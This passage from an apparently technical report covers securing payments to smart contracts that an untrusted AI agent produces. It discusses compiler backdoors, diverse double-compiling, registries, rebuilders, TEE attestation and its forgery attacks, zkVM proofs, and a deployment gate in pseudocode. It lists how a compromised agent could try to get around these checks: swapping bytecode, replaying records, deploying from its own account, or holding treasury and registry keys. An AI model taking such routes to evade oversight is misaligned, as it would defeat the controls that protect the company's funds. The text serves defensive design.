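G will almost certainly differ from the publisher's GCC binary, because T generates different machine code. But both binaries should carry out the instructions in GCC's source, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. Likewise, C₁ should equal C. If the publisher's GCC had inserted a backdoor into solc, C would contain code that C₁ lacks.

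The argument assumes that T, the machines and the comparison tool contain nothing malicious that affects this check, although T may have backdoors that affect other programs. It also assumes that T interprets GCC's source as GCC's developers intended, including any non-standard features, and that GCC is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. The assembler, the linker and the libraries that go into solc need the same care, since Wheeler notes that an attacker could hide the trigger in them.

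If the binaries match and the assumptions hold, C corresponds to its source. People still have to read that source and GCC's source to look for malicious code. If the binaries don't match, at least one assumption is false, but the cause may be something harmless, such as a timestamp.

Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and GCC. The method detected the corrupted Lisp compiler. It also worked on GCC, which shows that it can work on a large industrial compiler, but several earlier attempts on GCC failed for unexpected reasons.

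Wheeler argues against using T for everything, because T may be slow or lack features and because relying on T alone would only give the attacker a new target. Using T to check GCC instead means the attacker has to corrupt both. Repeating the check with other compilers forces the attacker to corrupt those too.

This advantage depends on T being independent of GCC, which digests cannot show. A participant in the online discussion of *ERC-8354* pointed out that two programs can have different hashes and still share authors and assumptions. For compilers, the main question is which compiler built T. If the same GCC binary built it, T may have inherited the backdoor.

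### Bootstrapping from a small seed

Bootstrapping builds a compiler without starting from a large inherited binary in which Thompson's code could be hidden. It starts from a seed, a program of perhaps a few hundred bytes of machine code that a person can read in full. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool from source, and that tool builds the next, until the chain reaches a simple C compiler, an old version of GCC and finally a modern one. People must still trust the computer that runs the first steps, and somebody has to review the source of every tool in the chain.

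Kettle uses a toolchain of this kind, StageX, to build its releases reproducibly. It then assembles its virtual machine image from the release and a published recipe. A company that wants to use Kettle can rebuild the image, compute the launch measurement and compare it with the published value before adding the measurement to its allow-list. It can instead import a signed list from a third party, but must then trust the signer. The measurement becomes useful evidence about a particular build once the hardware attests to it.

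### How often a published measurement can be rebuilt

Few projects that use secure hardware make such a check possible. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (*They don't care about this*, 2026) studied 115 deployments of software for TEEs, drawn from a GitHub list of open-source projects for SGX, an Intel TEE, and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They kept only active projects, and marketplace products they could buy without first contacting the vendor. For each one, they tried to build the software and reproduce the measurement published by its developers or given by its released binary.

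The researchers could not test 88 of the 115 deployments because the developers had not provided both the source and a reference to compare it with. They compiled 25 of the other 27 without help. They reproduced seven measurements using public documentation and three more after the developers supplied missing details, so 10 of the 115 deployments (8.7%) were reproducible. The rate was low mostly because material was missing. Among the 27 deployments they could test, it was 37%.

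The researchers found the cause of nine failures:

- Three projects had left out a build path, dependencies or configuration details, and matched once their developers supplied them. One of these, Gramine, needed a Debian 11 environment, although its documentation covered Ubuntu 22.04.
- Two needed dependencies that were no longer available, and the developers of another didn't know all of its dependencies.
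- Two generated a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured software.
- The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, depended on a secret that only its developers had.

For most of the others, the developers didn't reply and the cause remains unknown.

Among the 84 non-academic deployments, three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no specified build system. These tools make developers pin the versions of their dependencies. But the groups are small, and teams that choose such tools may already care more about reproducibility. There was no statistically significant difference in reproducibility between Intel and AMD hardware.

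Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, only one of whom called reproducibility a priority. Another said that an employee had spent five to six weeks improving it. That effort seems reasonable for a compilation service, since it would benefit every contract the service compiles. The service's developers should publish the complete build environment and the expected measurement, and create keys and certificates after launch so that these don't change the measured image.

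### Where to anchor the digest

The Solidity project already publishes digests of its compilers in the *solc-bin* repository, which holds current and historical builds and a list of them for each platform. Each entry gives the file name, version, source commit, download addresses, and Keccak-256 and SHA-256 digests. The project promises not to alter a published file unless the file is broken and leaving it alone would do more harm. Anyone who obtains the list over a secure connection can download the compiler from an untrusted mirror and check its digest against the list.

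The list shows why a version number can't identify a compiler. Each platform has its own binary of version 0.7.4, with its own digest. The Solidity project also rebuilt some older browser versions in a faster format and kept the originals, so one version can have two digests even for the same kind of environment. *svm-rs 0.5.25*, a tool that installs solc, gets Linux versions 0.4.0 to 0.4.9 from another organisation's repository, so the company's registry should record where each binary came from.

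The list protects against a corrupted mirror, but someone who took over Solidity's repository could replace a binary and its digest together. The company should therefore copy the digest into its own registry after checking the compiler, rather than fetch the digest for every build.

A signed list is the simplest registry. An attacker who breaks into the web server cannot change the list without the signing key, but whoever holds the key can show different lists to different people.

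A transparency log makes such tricks easier to detect. Its operator regularly signs a summary of all entries, and anyone with an older summary can demand proof that the operator has only added entries since then. Certificate Transparency uses this method for website certificates. A log offers "detection, not prevention", as a participant in the *ERC-8354* discussion put it. The operator can still add a rigged compiler, so somebody has to watch the log.

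A blockchain gives all its users the same registry, and a deployment gate that is itself a contract can read it directly. With a signed list or a log, someone would have to send the gate the entry with its signature or proof. *Native proof verification*, a proposal for Ethereum, notes that some networks built on Ethereum already deploy their own on-chain logic for approving zkVM programs. An on-chain registry suits the payment contract, provided that the registry keeps its entries in contract storage rather than only in Ethereum's event logs, which people can read but contracts cannot.

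A compiler registry needs rules about who may approve an entry, because recording a digest on a blockchain doesn't mean that anyone has approved it. AnchorRegistry, a contract described in the *ERC-8354* discussion, has no owner and lets anyone record any 32 bytes in its event log. One participant demonstrated this by recording a random value.

### What an entry contains and who may write it

An entry should give the gate what it needs to accept or reject a compilation record, and give outsiders what they need to challenge the approval. For the payment contract it could look like this:

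| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digest, hash function and type of object | SHA-256 of a container image | Ensures that everyone hashes the same thing |
| Platform | A processor type and minimum firmware level, if the service uses a TEE | Rules out unsuitable or outdated hardware |
| Allowed settings | Digest of a file listing approved combinations | Stops the agent from choosing a risky setting |
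| Source and build recipe | Source commit and digest of the recipe | Lets others rebuild the compiler |
| Build tools | Digests of the C++ compiler and libraries | Lets others try diverse double-compiling |
| Review | Names of the rebuilders and their signed results | Shows who checked what |
| Record verification | A public key or the identifier of a proof verifier | Tells the gate how to check compilation records |
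| Status | Approved or withdrawn | Tells the gate whether to accept new records |

ERC-8354 keeps some of this information outside its main registry. Fatonie and colleagues suggest a companion registry for a program's specification, source version, review method and ancestry. In the *ERC-8354* discussion, Firdani emphasised that such a record allows a claim about ancestry to be traced to someone but doesn't make it true. The underlying documents should also be public, because outsiders can use a hash alone to detect a change but not to judge it.

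Each field needs one meaning. In ERC-8354, a zero in the field for an agent-identity registry can mean that the operator never declared one, or that the operator declared one and later withdrew it. Participants in the discussion favoured a separate flag to distinguish them. Similarly, an empty list of allowed settings in a compiler registry might mean that every setting is allowed or that nobody has approved any. The gate should reject the record unless the registry entry explicitly allows the record's settings.

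The agent should have no permission to write to the registry. The service's operator may propose an entry but shouldn't be able to approve it. Approval could require signatures from two of three people outside the operator's team who have either rebuilt the compiler or checked the work of a named rebuilder. The agent's cloud account should have no access to their keys. The company also needs to inspect the registry contract's code, because anyone able to upgrade that code could bypass the approvers, and the stored entries would not show that anyone had this ability.

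### Services that run off-chain, and where checking ends

A compilation service will usually run on an ordinary server, so it has no contract bytecode to hash. A participant in the *ERC-8354* discussion had this problem with a server that signs judgments about agents' actions. The group agreed to broaden the identifier's definition to any collision-resistant commitment to the exact logic, provided that others can recompute the commitment.

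The participant then published a digest that combined a version label, the text of the server's rules and a particular version of its test suite. Anyone can recompute the digest, but it identifies the rules and tests, not the program that the server runs. The server relies on a language model, and its operator acknowledged that outsiders couldn't confirm which model and prompt had produced a given judgment. A compilation service, by contrast, uses a compiler that is a fixed file, so it can register the digest of its container image or its launch measurement, along with the allowed settings and the key that signs its records. The company would then know which program the server is supposed to run, but would still need evidence that the server ran it.

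The registry contract also needs checking. The developer of AnchorRegistry argued that the chain of verifiers ends when people recompile the contract's published source and compare the result with the bytecode on the blockchain. Another participant did this on three blockchains and found exact matches.

For a registry of Solidity compilers, however, this check can be circular. A rigged solc could add a hidden way to insert entries when it compiles the registry contract. Anyone who recompiled the contract with the same solc would get the same rigged bytecode, so the check would pass. Recompiling rules out such tampering only for someone with independent grounds to trust their copy of solc, such as a successful diverse double-compilation or a build that started from an auditable seed.

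## Proving that the registered compiler did the work

A correct registry entry doesn't show what happened when the agent submitted S. Proving condition 2, that the compilation record is true, requires evidence about the run itself.

There are four ways to get such evidence. The operator can sign the record, other people can repeat the compilation, a processor can attest to the run, or a zkVM can prove it.

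### The operator's signed statement

In the simplest arrangement, the service signs each record with a private key, and the gate checks the signature against the public key in the registry. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record could still be false, so the company has to trust the operator and everyone else who can use the key.

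The person who requests a build may be one of those people, because many builds run scripts that the requester supplies. *Build*, part of the industry specification Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), grades build platforms partly on this point. SLSA calls a compilation record "provenance".

| SLSA level | What the platform must do | What it takes to forge a record |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Produce a record, which may be unsigned | Almost nothing |
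| Build Level 2 | Produce and sign the record on a hosted platform | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| Build Level 3 | Also isolate builds from each other and keep signing secrets away from the user's build steps | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit |

For the payment contract, the user is the agent, so SLSA Level 3 is the first level that protects the signing key from a malicious build script. The slides for the talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* recommend letting a service that the build cannot influence decide whether to sign. They also recommend replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates and a public log, so that there is no stored key to steal.

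SLSA lists insider threats among those that Level 3 prevents. This is true of an insider who can only submit builds, but someone who controls the signing component can still make it sign a false record. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, attackers compromised the company's build server and added code to updates for its network management software. The source repository never changed, and only a forensic inspection of the build machines revealed the tampering. If that server had signed compilation records, they would have listed clean source next to the digest of a backdoored product.

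A signature is still worth having because it adds almost no overhead and makes a false record attributable. Anyone who recompiles S with C and gets different bytes can prove that the holder of the operator's key signed something untrue.

### Recompiling the source

The company can ask several outside rebuilders to repeat the compilation instead of trusting the operator. Each rebuilder obtains S and the settings, checks a copy of the compiler against h(C), compiles S with it, and signs the digest of the output. The gate admits B only if enough of these digests match h(B).

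Checking the output by rebuilding it works only if the same inputs always give the same bytes. A Solidity contract normally compiles to the same bytes when the compiler and settings are fixed, and each rebuild takes seconds. Making a large software project reproducible can take far more work. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Debian project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image, and 2.0% of the packages in its 2023 release were still unreproducible.

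To see how much several rebuilders help, suppose there are three, each has a 5% chance of being corrupted, and the corrupted ones collude. With only one rebuilder, the company would accept false bytecode 5% of the time. If the gate requires two matching results, the attacker needs at least two of the three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

If the gate requires all three to agree, the attacker needs all of them:

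0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

Requiring unanimity lets a single corrupted rebuilder block a deployment. The chance that at least one of the three is corrupted is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That risk is probably worth accepting for a contract that pays out irreversibly, since people can investigate a blocked deployment but can't recover a stolen payment.

These figures assume that one corruption makes another no more likely. Suppose instead that all three rebuilders download the same container image with the compiler inside, and run it without checking the compiler's digest. If the image is rigged, all three produce the same false bytes and sign them in good faith. With a probability q that the image is rigged, the chance of accepting false bytecode under unanimity is

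q + (1 − q) × 0.000125.

If q is 5%, the risk is 5.01%, so the second and third rebuilders add nothing. If q is only 1%, the risk is 1.01%, about 80 times the figure for independent rebuilders. Adding ten more wouldn't help, because the risk can't fall below q.

Checking the compiler against h(C) removes the most obvious shared weakness. But the image also contains libraries and the tool that computes the digest, so rebuilders should assemble their environments independently. Some shared weaknesses are hard for outsiders to see, such as Hugenroth and colleagues' example of rebuilders whose machines all have the same backdoored processor firmware. Three rebuilders who rent servers and store keys with one cloud provider are also exposed to the same intruder.

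Rebuilders can also get lazy and sign a copy of h(B) from the service's record without checking anything. The company can discourage this by collecting each rebuilder's result privately before the service publishes h(B). It can also occasionally submit a test record with a wrong digest and see who signs it.

Recompilation doesn't suit a company that wants to keep its source secret, because every rebuilder needs a copy.

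### Attestation of the build

A TEE can provide evidence about a run without anyone repeating it. Software inside an isolated virtual machine can request a signed report that contains the machine's launch measurement and a short field that the software fills in. If the software puts the digest of a compilation record in that field, the signature ties the record to the measured software. A certificate chain links the signing key to the hardware's manufacturer.

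The company no longer has to trust the operator's word, but it has to trust the manufacturer, the firmware and the measured software. That software must issue a record only after the compilation has finished, because the hardware doesn't check what the record contains.

Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system for ordinary software projects. It works as follows:

1. A program on the host starts a fresh virtual machine from a public image with a known measurement. The image includes the compilers, so the measurement covers them.
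2. A small recording program inside the machine starts an inner sandbox.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their digest. The recorder accepts one such digest, before any of the project's own code runs.
4. The sandbox builds the project and reports the digest of the output.
5. The recorder asks the hardware to attest to the image's measurement, the source digest and the output digest.
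6. The system publishes the attestation in a transparency log, and the recipient checks the file against the attestation and the log.

The recorder can accept the output digest in step 4 from untrusted code because the recipient will compare that digest with the file.

Hugenroth and colleagues used Tamarin, a formal verification tool, to look for attacks on the protocol, and it found none when the recipient made all the checks. Their model assumes that the TEE is trustworthy. The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, whose trusted components are outside the main processor. *Kettle* notes that attestations from this platform lead back to Amazon's certificates rather than a processor manufacturer's. A company that used it would rely on Amazon both to host the build and to attest to it.

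The researchers measured build times with an ordinary sandbox on the host, with a standard sandbox inside the enclave, and with a hardened one that intercepts every request to the operating system:

| Build | No enclave | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven projects in sequence | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |
| Clang, a large C compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
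| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Hugenroth and colleagues think NeoVim built faster in the enclave because the enclave keeps its files in memory. The hardened sandbox is more relevant when a compromised agent may have written the build script. The totals leave out the time to start each enclave, which is about 42 seconds. For a contract that compiles in a second, startup takes nearly all the time, but the service can avoid most of this delay by keeping a few enclaves ready.

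The main advantage over recompilation is that the build needn't be reproducible. The prototype built five Debian packages that were still unreproducible, without changing their source code.

### Kettle's evidence

Kettle gives the verifier a more detailed record. It computes digests of the source commit, the file that pins the dependencies, each dependency and the build tools. It combines these digests in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing any input changes the root, and the builder can prove that one dependency is in the tree without revealing the others.

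After the build, Kettle writes provenance.json in SLSA's format. The file contains the root, the individual input digests, the output digests and a random number from the requester. Kettle puts the file's SHA-256 digest in the first 32 bytes of the attestation's 64-byte field and the random number in the rest. The hardware's signature therefore covers the whole file, and the virtual machine holds no signing key that a build script could steal.

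The recipient then makes three checks:

1. The signature leads to AMD or Intel, the measurement is on the recipient's allow-list, and the random number is the one the requester sent.
2. The digest of provenance.json matches the one in the attestation.
3. The digest of the received program matches the one in provenance.json.

Kettle can also attest to the virtual machine before the requester sends any source. The requester then sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine, so the host never sees it.

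Kettle has no inner sandbox yet, which is risky if the agent is hostile. Its developers plan to add one, and they argue that Kettle meets the Level 3 requirements because a separate virtual machine schedules the builds. But the program that writes provenance.json runs in the same machine as the build, so a script that took control of that machine could change the file before the hardware signed its digest. A service that calls solc directly and refuses scripts avoids most of this risk.

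The other problem is that Kettle identifies source code by Git's commit and tree digests, which use SHA-1. Researchers have found collisions in SHA-1, so these digests may not identify a single source. *Kettle* argues that an attacker would need collisions in the commit and tree digests at the same time, but a collision between the Git digests of two files seems to be enough. A Git tree lists files by their digests, so swapping those files would leave both the tree and commit digests unchanged. Git checks for known collision techniques, which makes the attack harder, but the service can avoid the problem by hashing S itself with SHA-256.

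### Attesting to tests as well

The same hardware can attest to other work on the source. *Attestable Audit* pairs the build certificate with a second one, which links the same source digest and build configuration to the results of automated tests. The recipient checks that the two certificates agree on these digests, and that the running program matches the measurement in the build certificate. The company can then learn the test results for a program whose source it isn't allowed to read. The prototype covers only the second certificate, and runs Bandit, a security scanner for Python, inside an Intel TEE.

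A developer could run many tests and show only the favourable results, so the gate should specify the required tests and their settings. What a pass shows also depends on the method. A checked formal proof establishes a theorem about the program under stated assumptions, while fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs, shows only that none of those inputs caused a failure.

### When someone can forge an attestation

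Anyone who can forge the hardware's signature can combine the expected measurement with a record for any bytecode. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, makes this possible for someone with physical access to a server. It extracts attestation keys from current platforms, including machines whose attestation status was up to date. *Attestable Audit* puts the cost of the equipment at under a thousand dollars.

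AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD had no plans for a mitigation because physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treated physical attacks as out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

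For a compilation service, the answer depends on who owns the machine. If the operator runs the service on its own hardware, it has physical access to the machine, and it is also the party the attestation is supposed to keep honest. The manufacturers' exclusion then covers the case the company is worried about.

*Attestable Audit* recommends running the service on a machine that belongs to a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider. This isn't enough if the gate accepts attestations from any genuine processor. An attacker can buy a processor of the right type, extract its key at home and forge a report with the approved service's measurement. The gate should also check which machine signed the report. Intel notes that platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. The registry entry could use these certificates to identify the provider's machines.

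Other attacks didn't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers a flaw, disclosed by ETH Zurich researchers in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations using software alone. The attack worked every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the effect more cautiously as a potential loss of integrity and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. The researchers had reported the flaw in August 2025, so for about eight months the public could not have known that these attestations were unreliable. AMD disclosed further flaws with firmware fixes in May 2026, including one rated 8.5 that could also compromise a virtual machine's integrity (AMD, 2026).

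A neutral host doesn't help much against flaws like these, because the host is the party that can exploit them. But the company can recover from them, because attestations identify the firmware version and the gate can reject vulnerable versions once the manufacturer revokes them. The service then has to repeat the affected compilations on updated machines. If a compilation is reproducible, the new run produces the same bytecode and the company only needs a new certificate. Otherwise, the company may have to deploy a new contract, which is awkward if the old one already holds money.

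Extracted keys are harder to recover from. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attacks on builds are less opportunistic than attacks on secrets, because the attacker has to interfere while the build is running. But someone with an extracted key can forge a report at any time. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that if a processor model's key can be extracted, people should revoke everything built on that model and rebuild on a newer generation. TEE.fail worked on the newest generation, so at the time there was no newer one to move to.

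Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest a more robust option, which is to run the same reproducible build on TEEs from several manufacturers and require identical results. The company is then safe if at least one manufacturer's attestation is sound, even if it doesn't know which. However, the 0.0125% calculation assumes that different manufacturers' TEEs fail independently, and TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD.

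### Proofs from a zkVM

A zkVM provides evidence that doesn't require trusting the operator or a hardware manufacturer. It runs the compiler, records every step and expresses the record as a system of polynomial equations. It then produces a proof that these equations have a solution that fits the public inputs and outputs. If the proof system is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof for a run that didn't happen.

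Ron and Monperrus tested this with RISC Zero, a widely used zkVM, and ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines. RISC Zero produces a receipt that contains the proof, the compiled output and the digest of the source. The recipient hashes the source, compares the result with the digest in the receipt, and checks the proof against the agreed identifier for the compiler. The researchers compiled 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 files from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. They chose library files that ChibiCC could handle, and all 252 compilations produced valid proofs.

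They then tried four kinds of tampering on the library files:

- They checked the receipts against the identifier of a slightly modified compiler.
- They changed a function name in the source.
- They changed a function name in the compiled output.
- They presented a receipt together with a different source file.

Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests show that the recipient's software makes the right comparisons. They don't test whether someone could forge a proof, which would require a flaw in the zkVM or its proof system.

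The median times and sizes were as follows:

| | Random programs | OpenSSL files | libsodium files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation | 0.0092 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0023 s |
| Compilation with proof | 78.9 s | 80.6 s | 82.3 s |
| Verification | 49.9 s | 48.6 s | 48.8 s |
| Receipt size | 2.79 MB | 0.52 MB | 0.52 MB |

For the random programs, compiling with a proof took about 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation, and verifying the proof took about 5,400 times as long. Ron and Monperrus argue that the builder generates the proof only once and many recipients can then use it. But a recipient who has the source and the compiler would save almost 50 seconds by ignoring the proof and recompiling. A proof of a small compilation is therefore useful only if the verifier can't recompile, for example because it is a smart contract or isn't allowed to see the source.

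Verification time barely grew with program size, so for a compilation that takes several minutes, checking a proof could be faster than recompiling. But producing the proof would be slow. At the same ratio, a one-minute compilation would take about six days to prove, and the 54-minute Clang build would take most of a year. *Attestable Audit* concludes that these proofs are impractical for software builds, which is fair for projects of that size.

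Ron and Monperrus used two 2018-model graphics cards, and proving has since become much faster. By late 2025, zkVMs running on about 16 newer cards could prove almost every Ethereum block within 12 seconds. Proving the compilation of one payment contract is therefore plausible, though somebody would first have to make solc run inside a zkVM, and solc is far larger than ChibiCC. Solc is easier in one respect, because it produces the final bytecode itself, while ChibiCC produces assembly code that an assembler and a linker must then turn into a program outside the proof.

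The soundness of the proof also depends on the zkVM's code, which has had serious bugs. Versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 of RISC Zero lacked an equation that tied certain instructions to the right inputs, so a dishonest prover could have forged proofs of false results. RISC Zero's developers fixed this in 2025, before releasing the version that Ron and Monperrus used. In January 2025, the developers of another zkVM, SP1, disclosed flaws that could also have let a prover forge proofs. Every recipient with the faulty verifier would accept such a proof. Recompiling S would expose the forgery, so even a company that relies on proofs should have someone recompile its contracts from time to time.

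### What a smart contract can check

If the gate is a smart contract, every check costs gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Running solc in a contract would be far too expensive, but a contract can hash bytecode, check signatures and verify short proofs. The prices below are as of Ethereum's December 2025 upgrade, and later upgrades may change them.

Checking the kind of signature Ethereum accounts use costs 3,000 gas, so checking three rebuilders costs 9,000 plus some overhead. Intel's attestations use a different elliptic curve, P-256, and each signature costs 6,900 gas to check. A full attestation check involves several signatures, and the contract also has to read the certificates and check for revocations. AMD's attestations use a curve for which Ethereum has no built-in function. It is usually simpler to check an attestation outside the blockchain. The contract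 then receives either a signed result, which adds another party to trust, or a zkVM proof that the check succeeded.

The receipts in Ron and Monperrus's experiment reached 114 MB, far too large for a contract. RISC Zero can compress a receipt into a proof of a few hundred bytes. Verifying the proof takes four operations called pairings, which use 45,000 + 4 × 34,000 = 181,000 gas, and the whole verification uses somewhat more than 200,000.

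These compressed proofs rely on the same elliptic curve as Tornado Cash's proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's warning about the system behind Tornado Cash may concern this curve, and a company should find out whether it does before it uses such a proof to release money. Uncompressed receipts and recompilation rely on hash functions instead.

For the payment contract, the best choice is probably to require the operator's signature and agreement among all three of three independent rebuilders, because compilation is quick, the source needn't be secret, and the gate can check the signatures with little computation. The other options are more useful when one of these conditions doesn't hold.

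| Evidence | Whom or what the company trusts | Main cost | How it fails | What a contract can check | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | The operator and everyone who can use its key | Almost none | The operator, or an intruder, signs a false record | The signature, for about 3,000 gas | As a minimum, or when the company runs the service itself |
| Independent recompilation | At least one of the rebuilders, if all must agree | One compilation per rebuilder, and work to make the build reproducible | Rebuilders collude, copy each other or share a rigged component | Three signatures, for about 9,000 gas | The build is quick and reproducible, and others may see the source |
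| TEE attestation | The manufacturer, the firmware and the measured software | About 42 s to start, then 14–62% more build time | Someone extracts a key or exploits a firmware flaw, and forges reports | Intel signatures at 6,900 gas each, plus certificates; AMD's only at much greater expense | The build is large, secret or hard to reproduce |
| zkVM proof | The proof system and the zkVM's code | Thousands of times the compilation time | A bug lets someone prove a false statement | A compressed proof, for somewhat more than 200,000 gas | The compilation is small and the verifier cannot recompile |

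## Tying the compiled output to the code that runs

Anyone can deploy bytecode on Ethereum without using the compilation service, so a true compilation record protects nobody by itself. The company has to make sure that its money only reaches code that has a record, and that the code stays the same afterwards.

### Why forbidding deployment doesn't work

AgentCity forbids the agent that produces its contracts from deploying them directly. Ruan and Zhang store this rule in a management contract that lists each agent's permitted and prohibited operations. The list affects only software that checks it, so an agent can bypass it by deploying from an ordinary account.

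The company can't prevent such a deployment, but it can refuse to recognise the result. On its own servers or a private blockchain, it can give the deployment gate sole authority to deploy. On a public blockchain, the gate keeps a list of valid contracts, and everyone who could lose money consults it. The company's treasury, a contract that holds its funds, pays only contracts on the list. The supplier should also check the list before shipping anything, because a fake payment contract could show a balance but never release it.

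Only the gate may write to this list, and only after comparing the deployed code with the compilation record. AgentCity does not make this comparison; it only logs the digest of the compiler's output.

Uniswap V2, a token exchange, already works in a similar way. Its factory contract creates a separate contract for each pair of tokens and keeps a list of them. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, counted 524,109 pair contracts in October 2026, all running the same 11,293 bytes. Anyone can deploy a copy with malicious code added, but software that looks up the pair's address in the factory won't find that copy.

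### Credentials the agent must not hold

The agent can safely hold an account with a little money for fees and use it to call the gate. The following credentials would let it get around the gate:

| Credential | What a compromised agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| The treasury's spending key | Pay a stranger directly |
| Permission to write to the list of valid contracts | List bytecode of its own making |
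| The signing keys of the compilation service and the rebuilders | Sign a false record |
| The purchasing system's signing key | Approve a false supplier or amount |
| Permission to edit the compiler registry | Approve a rigged compiler |
| Permission to upgrade the gate, the registry or the treasury | Remove the checks |
| The administrator's role in the payment contract | Change the terms or the code after deployment |
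| Access to the payment software's settings | Point the software at a different gate |

Keeping a key in secure hardware doesn't help if the agent can make the hardware sign anything. The software that controls each key has to make its own checks before it signs. A rebuilder, for example, should sign only a digest that it has computed itself.

### A gate in pseudocode

The Solidity compiler produces two pieces of bytecode for each contract, creation code and runtime code. Creation code runs once, during deployment. It sets the contract's initial values and returns the runtime code, which the blockchain stores at the new address and runs whenever somebody calls the contract. The compiled output B therefore has two parts, and the record needs a digest of each.

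The company also supplies constructor arguments, the values that the creation code reads when it runs, such as the supplier's address and the amount. The compiler doesn't receive them, so the company's purchasing system adds their digest and an order number to the record. The gate below requires signatures from the service's operator, all three rebuilders and the purchasing system.

```
record:
    source       h(S), which covers the settings
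    compiler     h(C)
    creation     digest of the creation code
    runtime      digest of the runtime code
    arguments    digest of the constructor arguments
    order        purchase order number

admit(record, signatures, creationCode, arguments):
    id = keccak256(record, chainId, thisGate)

    require not used[id]
    require compilerRegistry.approves(record.compiler)
    require allFiveSigned(id, signatures)
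    require keccak256(creationCode) == record.creation
    require keccak256(arguments) == record.arguments

    used[id] = true
    records[id] = record

    address = CREATE(creationCode + arguments)
    require address != 0
    require codeHash(address) == record.runtime

    valid[address] = id
```

If any `require` check fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, including the new contract and the "used" mark. The gate marks the record as used before it deploys anything, because the creation code runs during the transaction and could call the gate again with the same record.

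The gate checks both the creation code and the runtime code because each check catches problems the other misses. Solidity allows inline assembly in a constructor, so a compromised agent could write an S whose creation code fetches its runtime code from another contract. The approved compiler would translate this faithfully and the creation digest would match, but the runtime check would fail. The runtime check does not cover the contract's initial values, which the creation code sets.

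In an honest run, the company approves order 1041, which pays a supplier 10,000. The service compiles S, the rebuilders get the same bytes, and all five parties sign. The agent calls the gate, every check succeeds, and the new address goes on the list. Before the treasury pays, it looks up the address and compares the contract's current code hash with the stored runtime digest.

Suppose the agent substitutes the compiled output by sending the signed record for order 1041 with creation code that contains an extra withdrawal function. The code's hash doesn't match the record's creation digest, so the transaction fails. If the agent then deploys the same bytecode from its own account, the deployment succeeds, but the contract's address isn't on the list, so the treasury won't pay it.

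A month later, the agent replays the record for order 1041. If it attaches new bytecode, the digests don't match. If it attaches the original bytecode to pay the same supplier twice, the gate finds that the record has already been used.

Each record needs the order number because two purchases from one supplier for the same amount could otherwise have identical records, and the gate would reject the second, legitimate one. The purchasing system must also sign only one record per order, because two different records for order 1041 would each pass.

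An attacker could also try to reuse the record on another blockchain. The gate's address alone may not prevent this, because developers can deploy a contract at the same address on several networks. For example, AnchorRegistry, the open registry from the *ERC-8354* discussion, has the same address on Arbitrum One, Base and Ink. The gate therefore includes the chain's identifier in the value the parties sign.

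An unused record stays valid indefinitely, so if the company cancels an order after everyone has signed, the agent can still deploy the contract. An expiry date in the record would limit this risk.

### What the gate costs

Most of the gas pays for permanent storage. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists the current prices and proposes much higher ones to slow the growth of the data that every node must keep. The table applies both sets of prices to a payment contract with 3,000 bytes of runtime code, about the size of the contract for wrapped ether, a widely used token. The gate fills eight storage slots: six for the record and one each for the "used" mark and the list entry.

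| Item | Current gas | Proposed gas |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the contract's account | 32,000 | 183,600 |
| Storing 3,000 bytes of code | 600,000 | 4,590,000 |
| Filling eight storage slots | 160,000 | 783,360 |
| Total | 792,000 | 5,556,960 |

Under the current gas schedule, the transaction also uses a base of 21,000 gas, about 15,000 to check five signatures, and up to 64,000 for 4,000 bytes of transaction data. This brings the total to nearly 900,000, of which the gate accounts for roughly 180,000. Deploying the contract by any route would use the rest. Any values the constructor stores would add to the total, whichever route is used.

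The proposed prices are part of Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next major upgrade. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that a test network would adopt the upgrade on 15 December 2026 with the new prices intact. The main network had no date in late November, according to *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Puts 15,000 Contracts at Risk* (Brooks, 2026). Those 15,000 are existing contracts that the new gas accounting could affect, and a new gate should avoid fixed assumptions about gas. Fees may not rise sevenfold along with the gas, because the price per unit of gas varies with demand.

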